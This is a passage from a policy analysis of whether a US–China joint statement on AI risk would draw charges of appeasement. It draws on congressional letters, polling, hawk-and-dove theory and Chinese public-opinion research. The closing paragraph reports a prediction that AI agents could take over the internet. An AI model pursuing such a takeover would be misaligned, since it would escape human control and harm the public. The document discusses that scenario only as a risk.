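While Democrats were attacking Trump over chips, many of them wanted him to talk to China about the dangers of AI. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for shared safety standards and "red lines", a permanent crisis channel, efforts to keep advanced AI from third parties, and meetings between American and Chinese researchers. In language close to what a joint statement would contain, they also wrote that the two countries were "vulnerable to the same AI risks" (excerpted in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

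Five days later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators wrote to Trump, asking him to raise AI with Xi at the highest level. The committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes the goal as a formal agreement. The letter called for talks on "enforcing human control over the use of autonomous systems" and on technical ways to verify that both sides complied.

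The senators' answer to the premise that China will not keep its word is verification, which makes sense only for an agreement with commitments. Because they were asking for much more than an acknowledgment, they would probably not attack a president for making one, though they might well attack him for doing nothing more.

### Republican objections to cooperation on AI risk

Some Republicans have attacked cooperation with China on AI risk. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, planned a panel at the Capitol on the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, known as existential risk. Two Chinese experts with government ties, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, were due to take part. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote that China was shutting American companies out of its AI industry while Sanders wanted to give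 it "a seat at the table". He pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*.

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a subtler criticism. He said that he respected Sanders's concerns but found them overstated, and that Americans should ask questions about AI's harms but not "partner with foreign adversaries" in that discussion. This is almost a pure example of the association cost, because Sobolik objected more to the Chinese participants than to the subject.

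Harrigan and Sobolik were criticizing an event held by a left-wing senator who also wanted to stop data center construction. Their remarks do not show whether they would say the same of talks Trump ordered. Even so, a president who signed a joint statement on AI risk would face both criticisms, and a Democratic president could expect Republicans to repeat them.

### Chips, trade and party

| Critic | Target | Main complaint | Objected to AI-risk talks? |
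|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt (R), 2023 | Biden | Concessions and broken Chinese promises | No mention of AI |
| McCaul (R), 2023 | Biden | Nothing in return; the entity list | No mention of AI |
| Harrigan (R), April 2026 | Sanders | Chinese influence over American AI policy | Yes |
| Blumenthal (D), May 2026 | The planned AI dialogue | Distrust of China and theft of technology | Yes |
| Schumer (D), September 2026 | Trump | Looser chip controls | Not in his criticism of the summit |
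| Wyden (D), September 2026 | Trump | Trade and rare earths | Not in his criticism of the summit |

The record of 2023 and 2026 suggests that the charge of appeasement depends more on chips, trade and party than on acknowledgment of AI risk. The clearest evidence comes from three men who signed the 2023 statement against Biden's meeting with Xi. In 2026, Barrasso and Daines defended Trump's meeting, and House Democrats were asking Rubio, by then secretary of state, to hold AI talks with Beijing. The three men may have believed that Trump would bargain harder than Biden, an advantage that researchers have studied in hawkish leaders, but party loyalty would produce the same pattern.

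The Democrats' behavior in September 2026 also supports this reading. Xi's visit gave them an ideal opportunity to attack AI-risk talks as weak, but many asked for more talks and limited their attacks to chips, trade and Taiwan. Kim, for example, was open to a dialogue in May, and in September he joined Schumer in demanding tighter chip controls.

Criticism has not always followed party lines, though. Blumenthal was suspicious of talks that some of his fellow Democrats wanted, and some Republicans pressed their own president over Taiwan. Support for staying ahead of China is also broad. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that members of both parties backed keeping the American lead in AI at a congressional hearing in June 2026. A joint statement that seemed likely to end that lead could therefore unite critics who had disagreed about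 the talks.

The main weakness of this evidence is that critics have never had a signed text to attack. The AI talks were a small item at both summits, and a short, solemn sentence bearing both presidents' names would attract far more attention. Democrats would probably find it hard to condemn Trump for merely acknowledging the risk after asking him for something stronger, while Republicans would probably be much less reluctant to condemn a Democratic president for doing so. If either president relaxed chip controls to get the statement, critics in both parties could attack it as the kind of concession they have opposed before.

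### What Congress can do beyond words

The president can issue a joint statement without the Senate's approval because it is not a treaty. Members of Congress who oppose it have to act through spending, defense legislation and investigations.

The best-known funding ban on cooperation with China is the Wolf Amendment, which Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, had added to a spending law in 2011. It barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using federal money for bilateral cooperation with China without specific authorization from Congress. Congress has kept renewing versions of it, and later ones let NASA proceed if it certifies in advance that the activity poses no risk of leaking technology.

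In May 2011, officials from the White House science office met Chinese counterparts despite the new ban, spending about $3,500 on the meetings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that they had broken the law. The Justice Department had already taken the view that Congress could not constitutionally use the ban to stop officials from conducting diplomacy for the president.

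A similar ban on AI cooperation would probably not prevent a president from signing a joint statement with Xi, but it could obstruct the work that followed. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the planned channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents would probably need dedicated technical staff, and suggested that they could work in existing AI safety institutions. Congress could bar those institutions from spending money on bilateral meetings with Chinese officials. The Wolf Amendment covers only bilateral cooperation, so a ban copied from it would still allow multilateral meetings.

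Congress can also limit what a president can concede. In September 2026 Republicans agreed to include several chip measures in the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. A bill from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require devices or software that track the location of advanced chips, and would make exporters report diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill 42 to 0. Another measure, which Risch, Schumer and Kim sponsored, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversary nations.

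These bills could protect a president from part of the appeasement charge. If Congress sets the chip rules in law, he cannot trade them for a statement on AI, and critics cannot plausibly accuse him of doing so. But judging by what happened in Geneva, a president with nothing to offer on chips might not get a joint statement at all.

Congress can hold hearings and investigations without the president's signature. On 20 November 2026, the day Trump returned from Shenzhen and told reporters about "joint guardrails", Republican committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino released the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The report covered American companies' use of Chinese AI models and was released under a headline that accused China of trying to get those companies "addicted". Its 12 recommendations included banning Chinese models from federal systems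 and contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Republicans could thus take a harder line on Chinese AI without criticizing Trump's talks with Xi.

Democrats will control the committees from January because they won both chambers on 3 November, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). A day later, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) counted 54 Senate seats for Democrats and allied independents, with two races undecided. The campaign was mainly about the cost of living and corruption, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of talks with China.

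By custom, a party's senior member on a committee becomes its chair when the party wins the chamber. If Democrats won both chambers, Cantwell and Gregory Meeks, who led the House letter, would run two of the committees most concerned with AI and China, and Warren and Wyden would run two others. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, has also argued for continuing the dialogue. He said the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). The Democratic chairs would have little reason to hold hearings attacking an acknowledgment of risk, but they would have good reason to ask what Trump had promised in the unpublished guardrails and whether he had offered chips in return.

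Trump can still veto bills and has promised to become "Mr. Veto", so Democrats will find it easiest to add restrictions to bills he can hardly refuse, such as the 12 annual spending bills. If he signs a statement with Xi at the G20 summit in mid-December, Republicans will still control both chambers.

### What voters tell pollsters

Polls from the summer and autumn of 2026 suggest that most Americans would welcome an official warning about AI. Their views on China depend much more on the question asked.

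| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 adults, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | The same | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| AP-NORC, October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
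| Quinnipiac, September | US adults | Could future AI systems threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| NTI/ReThink Media/YouGov, September | 1,000 registered voters | Does working with China to reduce catastrophic threats serve American security? | 79% yes |
| Chicago Council, July | US adults | Should the US pursue friendly cooperation with China or limit its power? | 57% cooperate, 40% limit |

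Judging by the Reuters/Ipsos figures in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, few voters would punish a president for the content of a warning. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same about competing with China. Most Republicans and most Democrats agreed about human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), but only about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

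However, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A president might find it easier to defend a statement that covers misuse as well as loss of control.

Support for caution weakens when pollsters mention the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but the same people split over whether the United States should slow down if it might fall behind. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted to slow AI down and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In a Quinnipiac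 poll reported by the Egyptian news site El Balad, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading in innovation, yet 69 percent called it important to keep competing with China. Many Americans evidently want both safety and competition with China, and a critic of a joint statement would try to persuade them that the president had traded one for the other.

The 79 percent figure for working with China probably overstates support for a joint statement on AI. China Review News reported that the question also covered nuclear risks and bioterrorism, so some respondents may have had nuclear weapons in mind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which sponsored the poll, also campaigns for cooperation against such threats. In the same poll, 85 percent preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race as quickly as possible, but that question did not cover whether they would accept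 a Chinese lead. Still, about three-quarters of Republicans gave the cooperative answers, far too many for the wording alone to explain easily.

Trump's most committed supporters are less friendly to China than the public as a whole. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, found that 63 percent of Republicans who identify with his Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement wanted to limit China's power. MAGA supporters make up 61 percent of Republicans, so those who hold that view are about 38 percent of the party, a large bloc in a presidential primary. Trump cannot run for president again, so Republicans who want to succeed him have more to fear from those voters than he does.

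None of these pollsters showed respondents a sentence about AI risk and varied whether China had signed it, so the polls cannot measure how much support a statement would lose because China signed it. The pollsters also asked their questions before anyone had campaigned against a signed statement. A voter who tells a pollster that the government should keep AI under human control may feel differently after a month of advertisements showing the president shaking hands with Xi.

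## Whether hard-line leaders pay less for conciliation

The Republicans who condemned Biden's summit with Xi and later defended Trump's may have been loyal to their party, or they may have trusted Trump to bargain harder. Many political scientists think that hawks, leaders who favor confrontation with rivals, face less political backlash for making peace than doves, who favor compromise. Their usual example is Richard Nixon, an anticommunist who visited communist China in 1972. If they are right, Trump could sign a joint statement with Xi with less backlash than a Democratic president would face.

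### Why voters trust a reluctant peacemaker

Voters know less about a foreign rival than their leader does, because the leader receives secret intelligence and expert advice. When a president tells them that an agreement is safe, they have to decide whether to believe him. A dove might sign a bad agreement because he likes agreements, but a hawk dislikes them, so if he signs one he has probably seen good evidence for it.

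In an invented example, an agreement with a rival would be safe in 100 situations and unsafe in another 100.

| President | Signs when it is safe | Signs when it is unsafe | Chance that a signed agreement is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 40 ÷ 44 = 91% |
| Dove | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% |

Voters are right to trust the hawk's agreements more, even though the dove would sign 50 more agreements that are safe. The hawk can win voters' support for an agreement more easily but reaches fewer of them.

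Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, built a model in which two distrustful states have two periods to learn whether they can cooperate. Neither knows at first what the other wants, so a government that cooperates early risks exploitation, and its voters have to judge whether the risk was sensible. Hawks fare better with those voters. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, takes from Schultz's work the further point that a leader from a hawkish party moves toward the political center when he seeks peace and may win voters there. A dove instead has an incentive to act tougher than he would like, so that nobody can call him soft.

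However, Schultz found that a hawk's advantage at home does not necessarily bring more cooperation from the rival. The tough reputation that reassures the hawk's own voters gives the rival a reason to doubt that he is sincere.

Survey experiments support both halves of this argument. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) compared how respondents judged hawks and doves who tried to reconcile with a foreign enemy. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and were more likely to see him as a moderate for doing so. The hawk kept his advantage even when the attempt failed, which matters here because a joint statement on AI could easily lead to nothing.

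*Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022), by the same researchers, used two experiments to test how Americans respond to conciliatory gestures from abroad. Americans were more willing to cooperate when the foreign leader was a dove. Goldfien theorizes that foreign governments, by contrast, would rather negotiate with an elected hawk than an elected dove, because the hawk can win support for the agreement at home. Xi might therefore doubt Trump's sincerity but still prefer to negotiate with him.

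### What doves pay to ratify a treaty

Doves can also make peace, but they may have to compensate the skeptics. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argued that if Nixon's opponent Hubert Humphrey had won the 1968 election, he too could have gone to China, "but his ticket would have been more expensive." They used a mathematical model and four historical cases to study arms control treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

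In the model, a politician's payoff from military spending is:

payoff = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, f is the share its rival spends, and g is how much the politician values what military strength can win abroad. Hawks have a higher g. If both countries spend 20 percent, that level is ideal for a hawk with a g of 0.8, but a dove with a g of 0.45 would prefer to spend 10 percent, even if the rival stayed at 20.

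If a dovish president would welcome a treaty that halved military spending even if the rival cheated, senators can't treat his signature as evidence that the rival will comply. They can look instead to a colleague who specializes in defense, knows as much as the president does, and is usually more hawkish than the rest of the Senate.

The specialist can demand something in return for endorsing the treaty, most plausibly more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. His endorsement is still informative when everyone knows the president made a concession to get it, because a hawkish specialist would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty. Other senators can therefore judge the treaty by the size of the concession, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium.

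They compared two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican president and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | What he offered to win support | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (R) | Submarine and bomber programs, largely in line with his own plans | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (D) | An increase of about 4% in defense spending | Withdrawn before a vote |
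| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush (R) | Little beyond reassurances | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | $85 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

Jimmy Carter had canceled a bomber and called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons, so hawks in his party distrusted him. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, compared the SALT II treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Another Democrat, Sam Nunn, offered to support it if Carter raised defense spending by 4 to 5 percent a year instead of the 3 percent he had requested. Carter resisted for months and announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

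Barack Obama's negotiators dealt with Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, at least thirty times before Kyl withdrew his support for New START. Obama kept the money for nuclear modernization in place and found another Republican, Bob Corker, to endorse the treaty. Still, only 32 percent of the Republicans who voted supported it. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told researchers that George W. Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal.

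The comparison between Bush and Obama is persuasive because their treaties had similar terms, and Bush's had weaker verification provisions. But Russia had invaded Georgia between the two treaties, Obama's included a new inspection system for senators to examine, and Republicans wanted to deny him a victory. In the model, partisan hostility has the same effect as hawkishness, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. They cannot show how much of Obama's $85 billion was needed because of his dovish reputation and how much because he was a Democrat.

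A president can issue a joint statement on AI without a Senate vote, so nobody could force him to offer Congress a concession in return. A Democratic president might still want to calm Congress with one, for example by supporting, in the week of the signing, Cotton's bill to track advanced chips. But that could lead China to reject the joint statement. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered as concessions, whereas the Chinese delegates in Geneva turned a conversation about runaway AI into one about chip controls.

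### Nixon's opening to China

Nixon had built his career on fighting communism before he flew to Beijing in February 1972 and met Mao Zedong. Few Americans could believe that he went because he sympathized with his hosts. In May he signed the SALT I agreements with the Soviet Union, and the Democratic-controlled Senate approved them almost unanimously.

Some conservatives objected. Representative John Ashbrook of Ohio ran against Nixon in the Republican primaries, partly over China, and won about a tenth of the vote in New Hampshire. Nixon carried 49 states in November.

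Nixon's aides relied on direct talks with hawks as well as on his reputation. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, met hawkish senators before the Moscow summit, and Nixon told him that the priority was "to talk to the hawks." During the summit, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, warned that the party's right wing would cause real difficulties but added that "they have nowhere else to go."

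Haig's remark suggests a different reason for Nixon's advantage. A conservative who disliked the opening to China could stay loyal without thinking it wise, because the Democrats were even more dovish. Nixon would have had this advantage even if voters learned nothing from a hawk's change of position. It also helps Trump, since a Republican who thinks he is soft on China has little reason to expect the 29 House Democrats who asked for AI talks to be tougher. A Democratic president would lack this advantage, because hawkish critics could vote Republican.

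### Reagan's sentence and Reagan's treaty

A much closer precedent for a joint statement on AI is the one Ronald Reagan made with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their Geneva summit in November 1985, which declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." With that sentence, the two rivals acknowledged a shared danger without promising to give up any weapons.

Reagan had little to fear from being called inconsistent, because he had already used the same words on his own in his State of the Union address in January 1984. The joint text added Gorbachev's name to them. Reagan also did not have to persuade anyone that the danger existed. Americans argued about how to prevent a nuclear war, but hardly anyone doubted that nuclear weapons were dangerous, whereas many people still doubt that AI could escape human control.

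Two years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles. Howard Phillips, who led the Conservative Caucus, called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. Conservative activists ran newspaper advertisements that compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who made the concessions at Munich.

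Reagan's long record as a hawk therefore didn't prevent the accusation, but it shielded him from most of the consequences. The Senate approved the treaty 93–5, with 91 percent of the voting Republicans in favor. Goldfien concludes that Reagan's hawkish reputation was crucial to winning support at home. The accusation came from activists outside Congress who could not win over many senators, while Carter had faced it from Jackson, one of the Senate's leading members on defense.

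The activists' best-known attacks were on the treaty, which removed actual weapons, rather than the 1985 sentence. An American president who wants to repeat Reagan's experience would do well to first say such a sentence alone, later sign it with the rival, and keep any commitments for a separate document, an order Trump has not followed.

### Trump's record on China and on AI

Most Republican China hawks in Congress deferred to Trump in 2025. He repeatedly delayed enforcing a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and he let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. A few Republicans, including Moolenaar, objected to the chip sales. Biden could hardly have expected the same deference. Party loyalty could explain this pattern as well as the theory of the hawk's advantage can.

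Trump's reputation as a hawk rests largely on the tariffs he has imposed on China since 2018. By the autumn of 2026 he had also licensed the sale of more advanced chips to China and hosted Xi on a state visit. Each conciliatory act makes the next one less surprising, and so weaker evidence that conciliation is justified. If voters come to think that Trump likes making deals with Xi, they have no more reason to trust a statement he signs than one signed by a dove.

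His record on AI complicates the argument further. Before the September summit, he called fears about AI a hoax and efforts to slow its development a "SICK conspiracy". A leader who signs a joint statement with China about losing control of AI both cooperates with a rival and affirms that the danger is real. A reputation as a hawk helps him defend the cooperation, but it isn't evidence that he is a good judge of AI.

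However, Trump's dismissals could make his warning more persuasive, by the same logic that helped Nixon. Voters might pay more attention to a warning from a president who had mocked the idea than to an expected one from a politician who had always feared AI, because the president would seem to have changed his mind against his own inclination. Levy and colleagues' finding that approval recovered when a president cited new information is consistent with this.

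The first of three problems with relying on this is that Trump not only doubted the risk but also described the people who wanted to slow AI as conspirators. That made it awkward for him to admit later that they had been right about the danger, even if he still rejected their remedy.

Republicans who opposed a joint statement could also quote Trump's own argument that slowing down would help China. His past dismissals of AI risk would therefore leave him more open to the charge of conceding to China, as well as to the charge of contradicting himself.

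Finally, the theory assumes a leader knows things the public does not. That is plausible for the location of Soviet missiles but less so for AI, unless the president has seen something like classified tests of a new model. And if the statement comes with Chinese purchases of soybeans or a relaxed chip rule, voters have a simpler explanation for why he signed it.

Being hawkish on China would thus help Trump mainly with the association cost, because few Republicans would suspect him of signing out of fondness for Beijing. It would do little about the inconsistency cost, but he could reduce that by explaining his change of mind before signing anything with Xi. A Democratic president who had warned about AI for years would have a consistent record on the risk but would find it harder to rebut the charge of being soft on China.

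### Xi's different position

Xi does not have to win an election, and Goldfien argues that this removes most of the hawk's advantage. If citizens can't vote a leader out, he has less need to convince them that an agreement is wise. Some autocrats answer to a party or military elite, but these elites tend to know enough about foreign affairs to judge whether an agreement is safe without relying on the leader's reputation. Goldfien concludes that doves are better placed than hawks to make peace in autocracies, because they want agreements more and have the freedom to pursue them.

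Goldfien tested this on the end of the Cold War and on the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. In both cases an elected hawk, Reagan or Israel's Menachem Begin, dealt with an unelected dove, Gorbachev or Egypt's Anwar Sadat. He found that Gorbachev and Sadat could make bold offers because voters did not constrain them, and that their eagerness made them attractive partners.

That freedom did not keep either man safe. Islamist soldiers who opposed the peace with Israel assassinated Sadat in 1981. Soviet hardliners attempted a coup against Gorbachev in 1991, though mainly over the future of the Soviet Union. An autocrat who provokes armed opponents or loses the confidence of senior officials may lose his office or his life, not just a few points of approval.

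Goldfien's theory implies that a tough reputation helps Xi less at home than it helps Trump. Xi also has no reversal on AI to explain. His reputation could matter more in Washington, because Americans respond less warmly to gestures from foreign hawks. Many might discount his signature as insincere, which would make it harder for Trump to argue that China had given something of equal value.

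## How Chinese nationalists and state media read concessions

Xi faces political risks at home even though he cannot lose an election. Senior Communist Party officials could in principle remove him, the security services could help or stop them, and nationalists could protest in the streets. The Chinese state also shapes much of the public reaction, because it controls the press and decides which angry posts stay online.

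### Officials who could turn on a leader

Fearon expected autocrats to suffer less political damage at home than elected leaders when they back down from a threat. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that this holds only for some autocrats. In her account, an autocrat faces this damage, known as audience costs, only if powerful officials can act together against him, those officials disapprove of backing down, and foreign governments can see that he is vulnerable.

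Autocracies differ most in whether officials can act together against the leader. An official who wants to remove the leader has to find out whether his colleagues agree, and he may go to prison for asking the wrong one. The Soviet officials who ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 could plan his removal because he did not control the KGB, the secret police, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterward. In what researchers call a personalist regime, the leader runs the security services himself and hands out the top jobs. Officials there are less likely to succeed in a plot and more likely to lose their posts when the leader does.

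Weeks tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by estimating how often countries answered threats from different kinds of government with military action. A country that believes a threat should be less likely to respond that way.

| Government that made the threat | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
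| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | About 44% |
| Personalist regime | About 48% |

Single-party governments, including China's, did as well as democracies, even when Weeks left China out of the data. The evidence for audience costs is indirect, though. Other countries may resist personalist rulers for reasons unrelated to the risk of those rulers being overthrown by insiders.

Her data also end long before Xi took power in 2012. China has since dropped its two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi has removed many senior officials and generals. If these changes have moved China toward personalist rule, officials are less able to punish him for signing a conciliatory text. But foreign governments would then have less reason to believe its promises, since hardly anyone in Beijing could punish him for breaking them.

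### Protests that the state allows or stops

Chinese citizens have less power over their leader than officials do, but foreigners can see the citizens' anger more easily. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that the leader can use this anger to show foreign governments that he is under pressure. Protests against a foreign country can turn against the government at home, and stopping them also does it political damage. Allowing them is therefore risky, which suggests that the leader means to stand firm, while a leader who stops them early probably wants room to compromise.

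In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Chinese authorities let students protest outside American diplomatic buildings. Two years later an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, killing the Chinese pilot, and the authorities kept protesters off the streets.

Weiss developed the argument in her 2014 book *Powerful Patriots*. *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss 2016) describes how, in later disputes there, the state mostly kept nationalist anger online. Chinese police suppressed anti-Vietnamese demonstrations in 2014 even though rioters in Vietnam had killed several Chinese workers. When an international tribunal rejected China's claims in July 2016, state media told readers on the messaging service WeChat that the best response was to ignore the verdict.

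If the police could keep people at home after those deaths, they could presumably manage the reaction to a joint statement on AI. A Chinese leader who planned to sign one would probably have censors quiet the angriest commentary beforehand. If censors suddenly allowed a burst of outrage instead, American negotiators could treat it as a sign that Beijing did not want to sign, or wanted more in return.

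Chinese officials have reason to exaggerate how much nationalists constrain them. Beijing often tells foreign governments that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. This claim helps in a negotiation by leaving the other side to find a softer text, but it does not always work. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, a survey of experts across the region, found that most took Chinese public opinion seriously in a hypothetical crisis. When Beijing mobilized the public, the experts thought China more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but the policies they then favored generally ran against Beijing's interests.

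### What Chinese respondents punish

Survey experiments measure public opinion more directly. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) describes two national survey experiments with Chinese internet users, run between October 2015 and March 2016. One presented an invented dispute, and the other reminded some respondents, but not others, of recent real events. Respondents then rated their government's handling of its territorial and maritime disputes.

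Chinese survey respondents disapproved more of their government when it explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, which resembles the audience cost that Tomz found among Americans. But they approved of vague threats that the government never carried out. Approval also rose when the government presented restraint as a step toward later success, and when respondents read reminders of China's humiliation by foreign powers between the 1840s and the 1940s.

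These results suggest that Beijing can attack American AI policy and cooperate on it soon afterwards, provided the attack contained no clear threat. A Chinese leader could also present a joint statement as buying time for China to catch up. That would please Chinese nationalists, but it would also help the American critics who suspect that this is China's aim.

But denouncing a foreign country can also hurt a leader politically. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that leaders who call attention to a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Disapproval rose when respondents read that American B-52 bombers had flown through China's air defense zone. Surveys already in the field when American warships sailed through the South China Sea on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016 also showed that approval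 of the Chinese government dipped after each patrol.

Vague boasts about Chinese strength therefore seem safer for Beijing than detailed complaints about American behavior. The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November 2026, China's foreign and commerce ministries took the riskier course by objecting, and Xi met Trump warmly three days later. If the earlier findings apply to chips, the objections made the meeting slightly harder to defend at home.

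Chinese citizens also dislike broken promises. Li and Chen (2018) ran survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval of empty threats and commitments, mainly because respondents worried about China's reputation abroad. Xi could therefore lose support if the public learned that China had broken a promise made in a US–China text, though state media would be unlikely to report it.

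### Reasons that let a leader back down

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) reports the experiment closest to the problem of signing with a rival. In 2015, Quek and Johnston gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader made concessions. Some respondents read only that he had conceded, and their approval served as the baseline. Others also read one of five circumstances or reasons. The last column of the table below gives an invented equivalent of each for a statement on AI.

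| What respondents read about the concession | Approval compared with the baseline | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pledged economic sanctions instead of force | Higher | China keeps its own export controls |
| China is a peaceful nation | Higher | China is a responsible AI power |
| Conflict would damage China's development | Higher | Uncontrolled AI would damage China's economy |
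| The leader accepted United Nations mediation | Higher | The text builds on United Nations work |
| The leader backed down under US military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks | China signs after new US restrictions on chips |

The same concession gained or lost support depending on why the leader seemed to be making it. Four of the five explanations increased support and only American pressure reduced it, so the public was not a fixed obstacle to compromise. Quek and Johnston concluded that American attempts to force China to back down could leave its leaders less room to compromise.

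This makes timing important for an AI statement. Xi could defend the same sentence more easily in a quiet month than in the week after Washington tightened chip controls. The reaction to an AI statement should still be milder than the reaction in the experiment, because a chip rule is not a military threat and a leader who admits that AI is dangerous gives up no territory.

Chinese opinion is not uniformly hawkish. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese public opinion in international conflicts, found that citizens weigh the costs of a dispute, that their support for the government is conditional, and that support for hawkish policies can fade. It also warns against exaggerating the state's influence over what people think. During the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, nationalism reduced China's imports and direct investment from Japan, so a government that wants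 trade to continue has reason to calm nationalists.

### Answers from a censored internet

Weiss and Dafoe checked whether self-censorship had weakened their results, because people who live under censorship may not tell a survey what they think of their government. Suppose that 70 percent of respondents really approve of a leader who stood firm and 50 percent approve of one who signed a joint statement with the United States. If half of the critics in each group report approval, the survey will show 85 percent and 75 percent, and a real penalty of 20 points will look like 10.

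The survey result would still have the right direction, because both groups hid their views at the same rate. It would be skewed if respondents were more afraid to criticize one decision than the other. They might feel safer criticizing Xi for being too soft on Washington than for being too hard, or they might feel less safe if he had signed the text personally.

Online samples also leave out many Chinese people, especially those with less education. In two Chinese online surveys with 4,008 and 3,193 respondents, about 37 percent had a four-year degree or more, compared with just under 10 percent of China's internet users in 2020. People with no more than a junior high school education made up more than half of those internet users, but only 5 percent of one sample and 1 percent of the other.

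Online opinion probably makes the Chinese public look more hawkish than it is. Weiss compared five surveys from 1998 to 2016 on subjects such as military force, American reconnaissance flights and China's island disputes. Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall, and internet users and elites were more hawkish than the wider public. Elite opinion matters for Xi because officials are better placed to punish him than ordinary internet users are. But a party official who would never give up disputed territory might still want help in keeping AI under control.

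None of these experiments asked about AI. Most concern islands that Chinese schools and newspapers have taught people to regard as stolen or threatened national territory. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about the wording of a statement on AI, though that could change if the state told people that the United States was using the statement to hold China back.

### Three reactions in September 2026

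Chinese state media and officials had an opportunity to say that after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 asking AI developers to slow down. He predicted that without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and wrote that slowing down worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, and wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

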